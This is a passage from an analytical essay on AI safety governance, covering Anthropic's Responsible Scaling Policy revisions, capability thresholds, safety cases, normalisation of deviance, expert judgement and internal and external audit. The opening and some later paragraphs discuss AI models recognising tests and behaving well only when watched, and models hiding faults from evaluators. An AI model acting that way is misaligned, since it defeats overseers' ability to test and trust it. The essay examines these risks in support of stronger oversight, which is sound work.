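The 1% figure also depends on the tests resembling real use. Three hundred rewordings of one request are closer to one test than to 300, and some real users search for the one request that makes the model fail. The model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. If it recognised every test and behaved well only then, it could pass a million tests and still misbehave in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) warns that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing".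 Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its models as of the summer, lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

Monitoring after release can help with minor faults. One day of use without any deletions is much stronger evidence than 300 test runs, provided the monitoring would have caught a deletion. Monitoring does not help with acts so harmful that even one is unacceptable.

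### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times since 2023 and publishes its reasons for most of the changes. This makes its record unusually good evidence of what happens to rules written for models that don't exist yet.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Set safety levels with required safeguards, and a commitment to pause if they weren't ready |
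| 2.0 | October 2024 | Replaced preset tests with a reasoned case that a model is far enough from a threshold |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Added and split thresholds, and dropped a commitment to define tests for the next safety level in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that one security standard covers |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Made the commitment to delay depend on competitors, and added Risk Reports and public safety goals |
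| 3.1 to 3.4 | April to July 2026 | Redefined the threshold for automated AI research twice, and gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust a say over outside reviewers |

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) defined AI Safety Levels, each matching a degree of danger to a set of safeguards. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

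Anthropic's (2026) log of updates to the policy lists where the company fell short in the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and in one domain staff hadn't designed the tests to establish the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of compliance.

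Version 2.0 was therefore more flexible. The board no longer approved specific tests in advance, because Anthropic's most accurate tests changed too often. The company also extended the interval between full assessments from three months of improvements to six, explaining that the shorter interval had led teams to run frequent tests at the expense of thorough ones. But it kept its commitment not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards.

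Version 3.0 changed the commitment itself. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. It promises to delay development if necessary in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue convincingly that the risk is contained, in which case Anthropic will match their precautions. It concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either applies. In version 3.1 it clarified that it remains free to pause in other circumstances, but it didn't commit to doing so.

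The new version also requires the company to publish more: a Risk Report every three to six months and its own grades on a list of safety goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records, for example, that in October 2026 the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters, almost three months early.

### Retreat or admission?

Some critics read version 3.0 as a retreat under competition. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi reproduces a list in which Nathan Calvin says the new policy "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when Anthropic can't provide enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's own explanation partly supports this reading. The company describes a collective action problem in which one developer pauses, others don't, and the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It adds that this had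 not yet happened, which means it gave up the commitment before a competitor had forced the choice.

Another reading is that the fixed rules were more specific than the science could support. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but that confidently ruling out that it had required more subjective assessments than it would like. It has since called specific lists of controls for future models "overly rigid". The personal essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* adds that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers didn't adhere to similar ones. The old policy therefore never bound the company as tightly as many people thought.

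The two readings explain different changes. Scientific uncertainty is a good reason to stop specifying tests and controls years ahead, and Anthropic had largely stopped doing so by 2024 while keeping its promise to pause. But uncertainty is a poor reason to drop the promise, because a promise not to proceed without a strong argument for safety is more useful, though also harder to keep, when nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous.

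Only the argument about competitors explains why Anthropic gave it up. That argument may be correct, since a careful developer that stops alone might lose its influence and achieve little else. But a developer that never intended to stop could make the same argument at any time, so outsiders learn little from hearing it.

### A threshold that was hard to read

In November 2026 Anthropic had to apply its revised threshold for automated AI research. The company considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. Doubling means making two years of progress in one, so if better chips and algorithms together normally give the equivalent of 9 times as much computing power in a year, they would have to give 81 times as much.

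METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data from the company. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's estimate that capabilities were improving at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Since the threshold is a doubling, the estimate couldn't show whether the models had crossed it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought the evidence showed that Anthropic had already crossed it.

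In a stock market filing on 2 November, Anthropic said that it might soon meet the threshold. According to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), it also disclosed that it had previously noticed such an acceleration only afterwards. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) compares two documents from the following week and points out that their statements can both be true. On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though this was uncertain. On 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall progress and the models it expected to build.

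The definition is about as exact as anyone could make it, but informed people still disagreed about whether and when Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Crossing it doesn't automatically stop anything. It can make the promises about competitors apply, and it makes outside review compulsory for heavily redacted Risk Reports that cover a model past the threshold. Because Anthropic based its finding partly on future models, it is unclear whether the review requirement applies yet.

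### What the law requires developers to write down

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining tiers for each serious risk they identify. These tiers must be measurable and based on model capabilities, and must include at least one that the model has not reached.

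The provisions that METR quotes let the company set the level of each threshold. SB 53 then requires the company to follow what it wrote, which gives it a reason to commit to less. OpenAI and Anthropic each keep a document for regulators alongside their main policy. OpenAI (2026) says that its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and covers practices that go beyond the law. Calvin's list describes Anthropic's separate compliance framework as weaker than its main policy, with nothing binding on internal deployment. A company may well be stricter in practice than its legal document requires, but a regulator can hold it to a written promise only if the promise is in that document.

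### Arguing that a system is safe

If a developer can't use a threshold to decide whether a model is safe, it can instead write a *safety case* for critics to examine. This is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Feakins and colleagues trace its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. A regulator who asks for a safety case needn't prescribe particular safeguards, because the company has to explain why its own are enough.

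Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report has a similar structure. Its section on misaligned models rests on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice, which Anthropic supports with its experience of earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately designed harmful training, how it trained these models, and its alignment test results. A critic can see which part she disagrees with and how much of the argument depends on it.

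Feakins and colleagues think that AI developers and allied researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" from safety engineering without enough of the method. In industries such as aerospace, engineers start a safety case at the beginning of development and revise it until the system is retired, so that it can influence the design. AI developers mostly use safety cases to justify deployment, after the system is built, on the grounds that tests found nothing dangerous. The result can be "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision without real scrutiny. Feakins and colleagues also criticise one published example for attaching test evidence directly to a claim without explaining why the evidence supports it.

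They propose arguing from earlier choices as well. A developer might change its training to limit knowledge of weapons, or consider in advance the danger of a new architecture whose reasoning is harder for people to read. This seems right, and such choices are among the few things a developer controls directly. But they support a weaker argument than an aircraft design does, because a developer who removes dangerous papers from the training data still has to test what the model knows. In Anthropic's report, for example, the claim based on its training processes is only that they were "somewhat unlikely" to produce unknown pervasive misalignment.

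The people who write a safety case usually also want the system to go ahead. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Feakins and colleagues discuss, thinks that writing safety cases harms people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Other researchers want someone to write an opposing "risk case". Feakins and colleagues object that safety authorities, including Britain's Ministry of Defence, have considered and rejected risk cases. They also say that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, so the rejection is weaker evidence against using one as a second opinion.

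### Rules that help and rules that force

More written procedure can make work better or worse. Studies disagreed about whether employees resent it, and *Two Types of Bureaucracy* (Paul Adler and Bryan Borys, 1996) argues that their reaction depends on the kind of rule. *Enabling* rules record what experienced people have learned and help others do the job. *Coercive* rules are meant to force effort and compliance from people whom managers don't trust.

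Adler and Borys identified four features of enabling procedures. People can repair the procedure when it fails, understand the reasons behind it, see how it fits into the wider process, and depart from it when a case requires it. Adler had studied NUMMI, a California car plant that Toyota and General Motors ran together. Assembly workers there timed their own tasks and helped to write the standard methods. Their work was highly formalised, but they could improve the rules.

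A protocol for running a biology test can be enabling in this sense, because it saves evaluators from rediscovering which settings matter. Anthropic's original three-month interval seems to have become coercive, since teams prioritised meeting it over testing thoroughly. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts helps the on-call engineer, who can cite it when a manager objects.

That rule also constrains the manager, which complicates the distinction. Evaluators need to be able to repair a test that no longer measures what it should, but executives with a launch to protect may need a rule that they can't change that week. A commitment to pause is meant to be coercive towards the company's own leaders.

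A developer could let evaluators change test methods freely, but require the board's approval and a waiting period before anyone loosens a threshold. Anthropic does part of this. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

### How NASA followed its procedures to disaster

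A more troubling objection to written rules is that an organisation can follow all of them and still cause a catastrophe. The sociologist Diane Vaughan made the classic argument for this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal one of the joints in its booster rockets in the cold.

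Vaughan studied the records and concluded that NASA's managers had mostly followed safety rules, although many people believed they had broken them to keep to a schedule. Engineers first found a damaged O-ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. The designers had assumed that hot gas would never damage these seals. The engineers reported the problem, analysed it and decided that the joint still had enough safety margin. NASA accepted the risk in its formal reviews, and the next shuttle flew safely.

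When later flights came back with more damage, staff repeated the same steps. Each time, they judged the new damage partly against what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*. It didn't require anyone to lie or knowingly gamble with the astronauts' lives.

On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA's managers challenged their reasoning, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation. People at NASA expected engineering arguments to be quantitative, and the engineers had little data on low temperatures. The coldest earlier launch had produced some of the worst damage, but they had also seen damage after a warm one, so their conviction that the cold was dangerous looked like a hunch.

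A warning about a learned system will often look like Thiokol's. An expert has seen something strange and thinks it matters, but can't calculate how likely it is to cause harm. If a procedure admits only measured results, people who follow it honestly will still discard her warning.

### Are AI developers drifting in the same way?

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers are predisposed to this kind of drift. It compares Challenger with the accident at Three Mile Island and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and identifies four mechanisms. Commercial or political pressure forces people who urge caution to prove their case. People take earlier successes as evidence of safety. The division of labour keeps warnings from people who could act on them. Outside oversight loses its independence, as when Boeing's employees did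 much of the certification work that the US aviation regulator nominally oversaw.

The second mechanism has a parallel at Anthropic, which gives its experience with earlier models as one of four grounds for thinking that its current ones aren't severely misaligned. That experience is legitimate evidence, but NASA reasoned similarly from flights that had landed safely. The inference also gets weaker if each new model is better at hiding a fault than the last.

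Other parts of the argument have less support. Barkett and colleagues say that at AI developers the burden of proof has already moved to those who argue for caution. Three of the four works they cite for this date from 2014 to 2018, before any frontier safety framework existed. OpenAI sometimes treats a threshold as crossed when it can't rule this out, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which are both evidence against the claim. The idea that oversight has eroded also doesn't fit AI developers well, because they never had a strong independent regulator, so the fact that they assess themselves is a real problem but not an example of drift.

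The paper examines three disasters, chosen because investigators had documented them thoroughly. It acknowledges that these cases show how the mechanisms work, "not how often they end in failure". But a claim that developers are predisposed to fail depends on that frequency. Most companies have deadlines, divide their work and take comfort from past success. To find out whether these features predict disaster, we would also need to study organisations that had all of them and avoided disaster.

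The Berkeley researchers chose organisations with good safety records, so they had the opposite problem. Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found such dynamics in all five industries it covered, from oil and gas to healthcare. If these dynamics are that common, they can't by themselves explain why disasters are rare.

Barkett and colleagues concede that we would also expect companies that are learning to loosen their policies. They propose distinguishing learning from normalisation by when companies revise their policies. Learning should lead to revisions after new safety information, whereas normalisation should lead to revisions after competitive events.

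Anthropic's policy changes are mixed by this criterion. The company stopped specifying its tests in advance after a year of experience with them, which looks like learning. It lengthened the interval between assessments after missing the shorter one by three days, which could be learning or normalisation. Its main reason for dropping the commitment to pause was competition, so that change counts as normalisation, although Anthropic announced it, whereas NASA's staff didn't recognise their drift. Some later revisions made the policy stricter, such as one giving the Trust the power to request outside reviews. These classifications rely on the company's own account of its reasons, which may be incomplete.

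In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) warn of "symbolic compliance" and of organisations that carry out audits and write documentation without checking whether these reduce harm. They also apply Leveson's distinction between reliability and safety to AI, arguing that a model's good test results don't establish that the whole system is safe. Their suggestions include creating senior safety roles and rewarding people who are habitually critical.

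Barkett and colleagues doubt that adding rules will be enough, because drift happens while people follow rules. But written rules make some kinds of drift visible. Anyone can compare Anthropic's 2023 and 2026 policies, because the company published both. NASA's reviewers went wrong partly by comparing each damaged O-ring with the damage they had already accepted. A developer could guard against that mistake by having its evaluators judge every new model against both the earliest and current versions of a threshold, and explain any difference between the verdicts.

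## When can expert judgement be relied on, and who should check it?

AI developers depend on expert judgement however many rules they write, because even with a detailed threshold, somebody must decide whether a strange test result counts. Some of that judgement deserves much more trust than the rest, and psychologists have a fairly good account of how to tell which. By that account, a researcher who chooses training settings can become a real expert, but someone who has to say whether a model could cause a catastrophe has had almost no chance to learn how.

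### What experts notice before a procedure does

In their 2009 paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein describe nurses in neonatal intensive care who could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. When researchers asked the nurses how they did it, they couldn't say at first. The researchers then took them through particular cases and identified the signs the nurses were responding to. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, and some had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, so a procedure based only on textbooks would have omitted them.

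An AI developer's procedures have the same limitation, because the people who write them can include only what they have thought of. The safety researcher at OpenAI who asked colleagues to check for the word "goblin" had come across a few goblins, but no test score had indicated a problem. Someone who reads model outputs all day learns what ordinary ones look like, and may notice an odd one long before anyone can define what is odd about it. Aircraft carrier crews use this kind of knowledge by giving authority to whoever has the relevant skill when the pace of operations increases. A developer that acts only on measured results will disregard such warnings, as NASA did before the Challenger launch.

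Discretion can also lead to better rules. After a second study confirmed the findings at another hospital, researchers turned the signs the nurses had noticed into a training programme for new staff. A developer could interview its evaluators about the transcripts that worried them, then write a test for what they had noticed.

### When an intuition deserves trust

Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about experts. Klein had studied firefighting commanders, who usually considered only one plan. They imagined how it would play out, adjusted it if necessary and acted, often very successfully. Kahneman had begun his career assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could foresee how each candidate would do, and he stayed confident even after statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless.

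They concluded that both experiences were typical of their settings. A skilled intuition is a form of recognition, in which something about a situation calls up what the expert has learned from earlier ones. This requires two conditions:

- The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, even if the expert can't name them.
- The expert must have had the opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice with feedback that is quick and clear.

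The environment can still involve a lot of chance. Poker qualifies because good players reliably make better bets, even though they often lose. Long-term political forecasting doesn't qualify, since the highly educated experts Philip Tetlock followed for years predicted distant events no better than untrained newspaper readers.

Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein borrow the example of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, but he didn't wash his hands in between, so he infected them and his predictions came true.

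An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions for reliable judgement hold. People feel confident when their information is consistent, even if it is thin or repetitive. Five reviewers who have read the same reassuring test results may therefore all be very confident. Kahneman and Klein also think that most professionals are skilled at some parts of their work and not at others, and that neither the professionals nor observers can easily tell which parts are which. For example, auditors may be good at checking hard figures such as unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

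### Training settings and catastrophes

Choosing training settings for small models meets both conditions fairly well. Researchers can learn how the settings affect the loss, each run gives a clear result, and a team can try hundreds of combinations. Feedback gets scarcer as models grow, and it covers only what the team measures. OpenAI's reward for a nerdy style appeared to work well for months before anyone connected it with the models' mentions of goblins. Researchers who are good at improving a score may therefore still fail to foresee side effects.

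Judging whether a model could cause a catastrophe meets neither condition well. Evaluators have seen almost no catastrophes, and the models they study keep changing. Suppose an expert says that each major release carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, while a colleague says 5%. After 20 releases, the probability that nothing has gone wrong is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82 if the first expert is right, and 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36 if the second is right.

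Twenty uneventful releases would therefore favour the lower estimate by a factor of only about 2.3. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely should still give the higher one a probability of about 30%. Twenty releases may also take years, and the earlier record becomes less relevant as the models become more capable.

The feedback that does arrive is hard to interpret. If a release causes no harm, the model may have been harmless, the safeguards may have worked, or nobody may have tried the dangerous request yet. An evaluator who blocks a release rarely finds out whether she was right. Some mistakes do come to light. For example, OpenAI responders mistakenly advised in June 2026 that a suspicious evaluation could continue. But a company can't plan to train its experts on such incidents.

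Formulas often do at least as well as expert judgement. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared human judgement with mechanical methods. The mechanical methods did better in 63 studies, human judges did better in 8, and there was no difference in 65. Formulas do better in hard-to-predict settings partly because they are consistent, whereas people often give different answers to the same case on different days. But a formula needs many similar cases, a measurable outcome, and conditions that won't soon change. A developer might have all of these for predicting which user accounts are trying to misuse a model. It has none of them for catastrophes, so experts' lack of skill there doesn't show that a formula would do better.

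A developer can make expert judgement easier to check by splitting it into parts that provide feedback. Evaluators can write down the score they expect before each test. Other staff can train a hidden fault into a model, as Hubinger and colleagues did, and see who finds it. After a few hundred such predictions, the company would have some evidence about whose judgement to trust on similar questions. Someone who finds planted faults may still miss a fault that nobody has imagined.

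Experts' warnings also seem to deserve more trust than their reassurances. To notice an abnormal output, evaluators need to know what normal outputs look like, which they learn through plenty of practice. To say that a model is safe, they would have to know that it won't do anything dangerous in situations they haven't seen. A developer can therefore consistently let an evaluator halt a run on intuition alone while requiring more than intuition to approve a release.

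### How well AI experts have predicted AI

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested experts on more measurable questions. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores a 2022 forecasting tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in fields such as AI and nuclear weapons, and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

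The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has also run a regular panel since 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a survey the panel completed in late 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares the survey's forecasts and others with what had happened by autumn 2026.

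| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025? | 8.6% (experts), 2.3% (superforecasters) | Yes, in July 2025 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Best score in 2026 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 14% (median expert) | At least 33% | Forecasting Research Institute |
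| Score on FrontierMath, a mathematics test, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who was more optimistic than most) | 94% by September 2026 | Todd |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 | Todd |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 | Todd |

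The experts mostly expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave the actual results on four measures of AI ability an average probability of 24.6%, while superforecasters gave them 9.7%.

Faster progress in language models could explain all four misses, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four. Multiplying the experts' own probabilities gives a chance of only about 0.2% that all four results would happen (0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435 × 0.086), but that calculation assumes the results were unrelated. Some of the tests are also small. According to a reader's comment on FRI's report of the panel, the 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro came from five correct answers to 15 problems.

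Experts sometimes overestimate technology too. The same tournament's forecasters were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now. He is a member of the panel, so he is partly assessing his own forecasts, although he reports that two of them were badly wrong.

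If experts expect a model to stay below a capability threshold for another year, its developer should test for that capability well before then, because experts have recently tended to underestimate how quickly models improve. Developers' own staff may forecast better than outside experts, since they see unreleased models, but Anthropic has said that it noticed an earlier acceleration only afterwards.

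The tournament helps much less in deciding whose view of catastrophe to accept. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) found almost no correlation between how accurate people were on the short-term questions and how likely they thought various disasters were by 2100. An executive therefore can't assume that the best forecaster of test scores also gives the best estimate of extinction risk. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a later survey that repeated a 2025 question about AI's effects on society by 2040. Repeating the question shows whether people have changed their minds, but it will be many years before anyone knows who was right.

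When a chief executive consults only one expert, the advice also depends to a large extent on which expert they choose. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts made up about half of the total variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the other half. Asking several people separately and taking the median is better. In the 2022 tournament this improved accuracy considerably, although even the median did not clearly beat extending the current trend.

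*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* goes further and argues that estimates of extinction risk from AI make vague intuitions look precise. Its authors support forecasting in general, and one of them advises FRI's panel, but they object that no validated model or method supports these estimates. This seems right, and it is a good reason not to let a release depend on whether an expert says 1% or 2%. But a developer still has to decide whether to release the model, and an unreliable estimate of danger is not evidence that the model is safe. An expert's reasons are probably more useful than the number, because other people can examine them.

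### The people who know most have a stake

An expert with excellent judgement about a model probably helped build it, and their pay, shares and reputation may all depend on its success.

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, points out that the people who develop a model often also evaluate it during training. They want to finish and release the model quickly, so they may play down a worrying result, perhaps without realising it. Everyone involved also has a reason to conclude that the existing safeguards are good enough, because pausing would be extremely expensive.

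People with a stake in a question can still be right about it. Todd finds that the leaders of AI companies, who have an obvious interest in talking up their products, predicted recent progress better than almost anyone else and were only slightly too optimistic. Interests can also push in the other direction, since a safety researcher's standing depends partly on other people believing that the risks are serious. A stake mainly makes it harder for others to know how much weight to give someone's opinion. Asking an engineer whether her shares have influenced her won't settle it, because people have little insight into where their intuitions come from.

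### Three lines of defence

Banks and many other large companies deal with this problem by separating the people who take risks from the people who check them. The usual arrangement is the *three lines model*, formerly called the three lines of defence. The first line makes and sells the product and is responsible for managing its risks. The second provides expertise on risk, and monitors and challenges the first. The third is *internal audit*, a team that reports to the board of directors instead of to management on whether the other two are doing their jobs.

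At an AI developer, the training and product teams would be the first line. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group looks like part of a second line, because it reviews the work of others but answers to the company's leadership. Anthropic has a team explicitly assigned to show how the company's alignment methods could fail, which is also a second-line task. The boundaries are less clear than in a bank, because a safety researcher who designs a training method to make a model honest is also building the product. Somebody else should therefore judge whether the method worked.

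A second line can understand the models well because its members work with them every day, but the chief executive can ignore its advice, cut its budget or replace its head. Sagan's warning about redundancy also applies to the three lines.

### What internal audit could add

Schuett argues that AI developers also need the third line, internal audit. Most directors work part-time and depend for information on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. If the chief risk officer tells the board that risk is low, the head of internal audit can tell it that the method behind that conclusion is flawed.

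Internal auditors could do several useful things without being the company's best AI researchers. They could ask how the company chose its evaluations and find out which ones other developers run. They could sit in when staff discuss the results and challenge convenient interpretations. Schuett also suggests that they try to predict later test results from earlier ones, so that decision-makers would know how far to trust the tests. To check whether a company follows its own safety framework, they could attend meetings, interview staff and read documents. They could also hire outsiders to try to break into its systems.

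In an article covering events up to 2024, Schuett found that no leading developer seemed to have an internal audit function, based on public information. He acknowledged that some might have one under another name. Research on other industries associates internal audit with stronger internal controls and less fraud, though this may be because well-run companies are more likely to set up good audit teams.

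Schuett acknowledges several drawbacks. Auditors slow things down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thinks an audit could plausibly have found flaws in its methods and added weeks or months. Senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are supposed to be independent. Very few people know both auditing and AI, and the field has no settled methods for auditors to apply.

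Kahneman and Klein's example of the auditors is relevant to this last difficulty. An internal auditor could easily establish that staff raised a pass mark after seeing the score, but her judgement of whether the original pass mark was right would be much less reliable. Internal audit is therefore a good defence against a company departing from its procedures, but a poor one against careful procedures that test for the wrong thing.

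### Ways for staff to object

An auditor may never hear about the problem that most worries an engineer. Schuett imagines an engineer who believes a model shows early signs of seeking power, while the head of research wants to release it and threatens to fire her if she speaks up. He proposes that internal audit receive such reports, since it doesn't answer to the head of research and can take the matter to the board. Because internal audit is part of the company, the engineer can also share confidential details that would be dangerous to publish.

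Protection of this kind gets information to people who might act on it, but it doesn't ensure that they act or show whether the engineer is right.

A company can make objecting more normal with the *premortem*, a method that Klein developed and Kahneman also recommends. Before a project goes ahead, team members imagine it has ended in disaster and take two minutes to write down why. Everyone then reads out their reasons, starting with the leader. Members of an organisation gradually stop voicing doubts once it has committed to a plan, and the exercise makes voicing them part of the job. A team could easily do this in the week before a release, but someone with authority would still have to decide which of the listed worries justify a delay.

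### What public dissent shows about private channels

In July 2026 employees of AI developers made their disagreement public in a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. In September the broadcaster NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned before his shares in the company vested, warning that AI could kill all humans.

An employee who goes public was presumably dissatisfied with what he could achieve inside the company, but none of these cases is proof by itself that internal channels had failed. Managers may have ignored him, or they may have listened carefully and disagreed. He may also want something no manager could give him, such as a slowdown across the whole industry. A single company can't slow down its competitors, so he would have a good reason to address the public even if his employer's channels worked perfectly.

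Coxon's resignation is strong evidence that he meant what he said, because giving up shares is expensive. It is much weaker evidence that he was right, since he, like everyone else, lacks feedback on his opinion about extinction. His former colleagues' silence is also hard to interpret. They may disagree with him, agree but think they can do more good by staying, or be waiting for their own shares.

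We can learn more about internal channels from the case of the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, because they also took their concerns to board members. OpenAI denies that it dismissed them for speaking up. Outsiders could check that denial if an independent auditor had recorded what the researchers reported, to whom, and what the company did about it.

The leaders of both companies have come to accept much of their critics' argument. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, called for the industry to coordinate on the pace of progress, and Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing. These statements leave open what an employee should do when his own company seems to be going too fast.

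### Auditors and evaluators from outside

Outside auditors don't depend on the chief executive for promotion. In the White House accord of September 2026, the heads of six technology companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary, so a company that disregards its auditor's conclusions risks embarrassment but no legal penalty. Illinois's SB 315 also uses outside auditors.

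*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that auditors should oversee the company rather than each model. Developers update their models almost every week, and a new training method can produce advanced models that fall outside a rule written for the old one. Such an auditor could also examine models that the company uses only internally. This approach suits learned systems well, because certifying one version of a model may reveal little about the next.

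A developer that can hire and dismiss its auditor may end up with a lenient one. Ball proposes that government authorise and supervise several private bodies, which would compete to certify developers. Taking part would be voluntary, and developers that did so would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Competition might produce better methods of checking, but it could also reward the most lenient body. Ball includes safeguards against this, but the scheme would depend on government being willing to use them.

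Amodei's essay also proposed *embedded evaluators*, people from outside organisations who work inside a developer. Anthropic committed to admitting them whatever other companies did, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Unlike someone who reads only a finished report, an embedded evaluator could see test results before anyone had tidied them up, and could notice when an engineer seemed worried and ask why.

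Anthropic already has some experience of review by outsiders. METR's review of its Risk Report showed that outsiders who are given a developer's sensitive material can still reach conclusions the developer doesn't welcome. But METR had no power to delay anything, and it examined a document that Anthropic had already written.

Evaluators embedded in a team may come to share its hopes and deadlines. Rotating them between companies would help, but would lose some of the knowledge they had built up. A company's promise to admit evaluators is much less informative than the terms of their access. An evaluator whom the company can send home, who can't see internally deployed models, or who needs permission to publish is closer to a consultant than to an independent check. Even an evaluator with full access can only warn people, unless the developer also gives her the right to stop some of its work.

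### Do outsiders know enough to judge?

An obvious objection is that outsiders don't understand the models. If the people who trained a learned system can't fully explain it, an auditor has little hope of understanding it in three weeks. This objection has some force, because much of what experienced staff know resembles what the nurses knew, and no auditor will find it in the files.

Outsiders' lack of expertise matters much more for some judgements than for others. An outsider doesn't need to understand a neural network to find out whether a required test took place, whether anyone with doubts was left out of the meeting, or whether the board received the same results as the evaluators. Insiders know far more about the model, but they also have hardly any practice at judging whether it could cause a catastrophe. They have had no more feedback than anyone else on whether such models cause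 disasters.

Outsiders can also catch mistakes that experts make in their own field. After the Forecasting Research Institute launched its panel, a writer known as titotal, who presumably knew the survey less well than its designers, discussed an error in the framing of one question with the institute. According to comments on its post *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised both the post and its report.

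Such checks seem to be rare in safety research. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked at ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations properly. This was a small pilot in which one person classified every paper, and the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as about 28% within the margin of error. The result still suggests that researchers in this field are more willing to admit doubts than to have someone else test their results.

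Navaie aims to make AI safety claims auditable, so that independent people can inspect and dispute them. This is more modest than certifying a system as safe, which he doesn't think outside checks can do. Aircraft designers can work to a target of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours because they have long records and well-understood failure modes, and AI developers have neither. A developer could start making its claims auditable by having its staff lodge their predictions with an outside evaluator before each major test. The evaluator could count the wrong predictions without knowing how the model works.

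## How do drug developers organise around products they cannot derive from a design?

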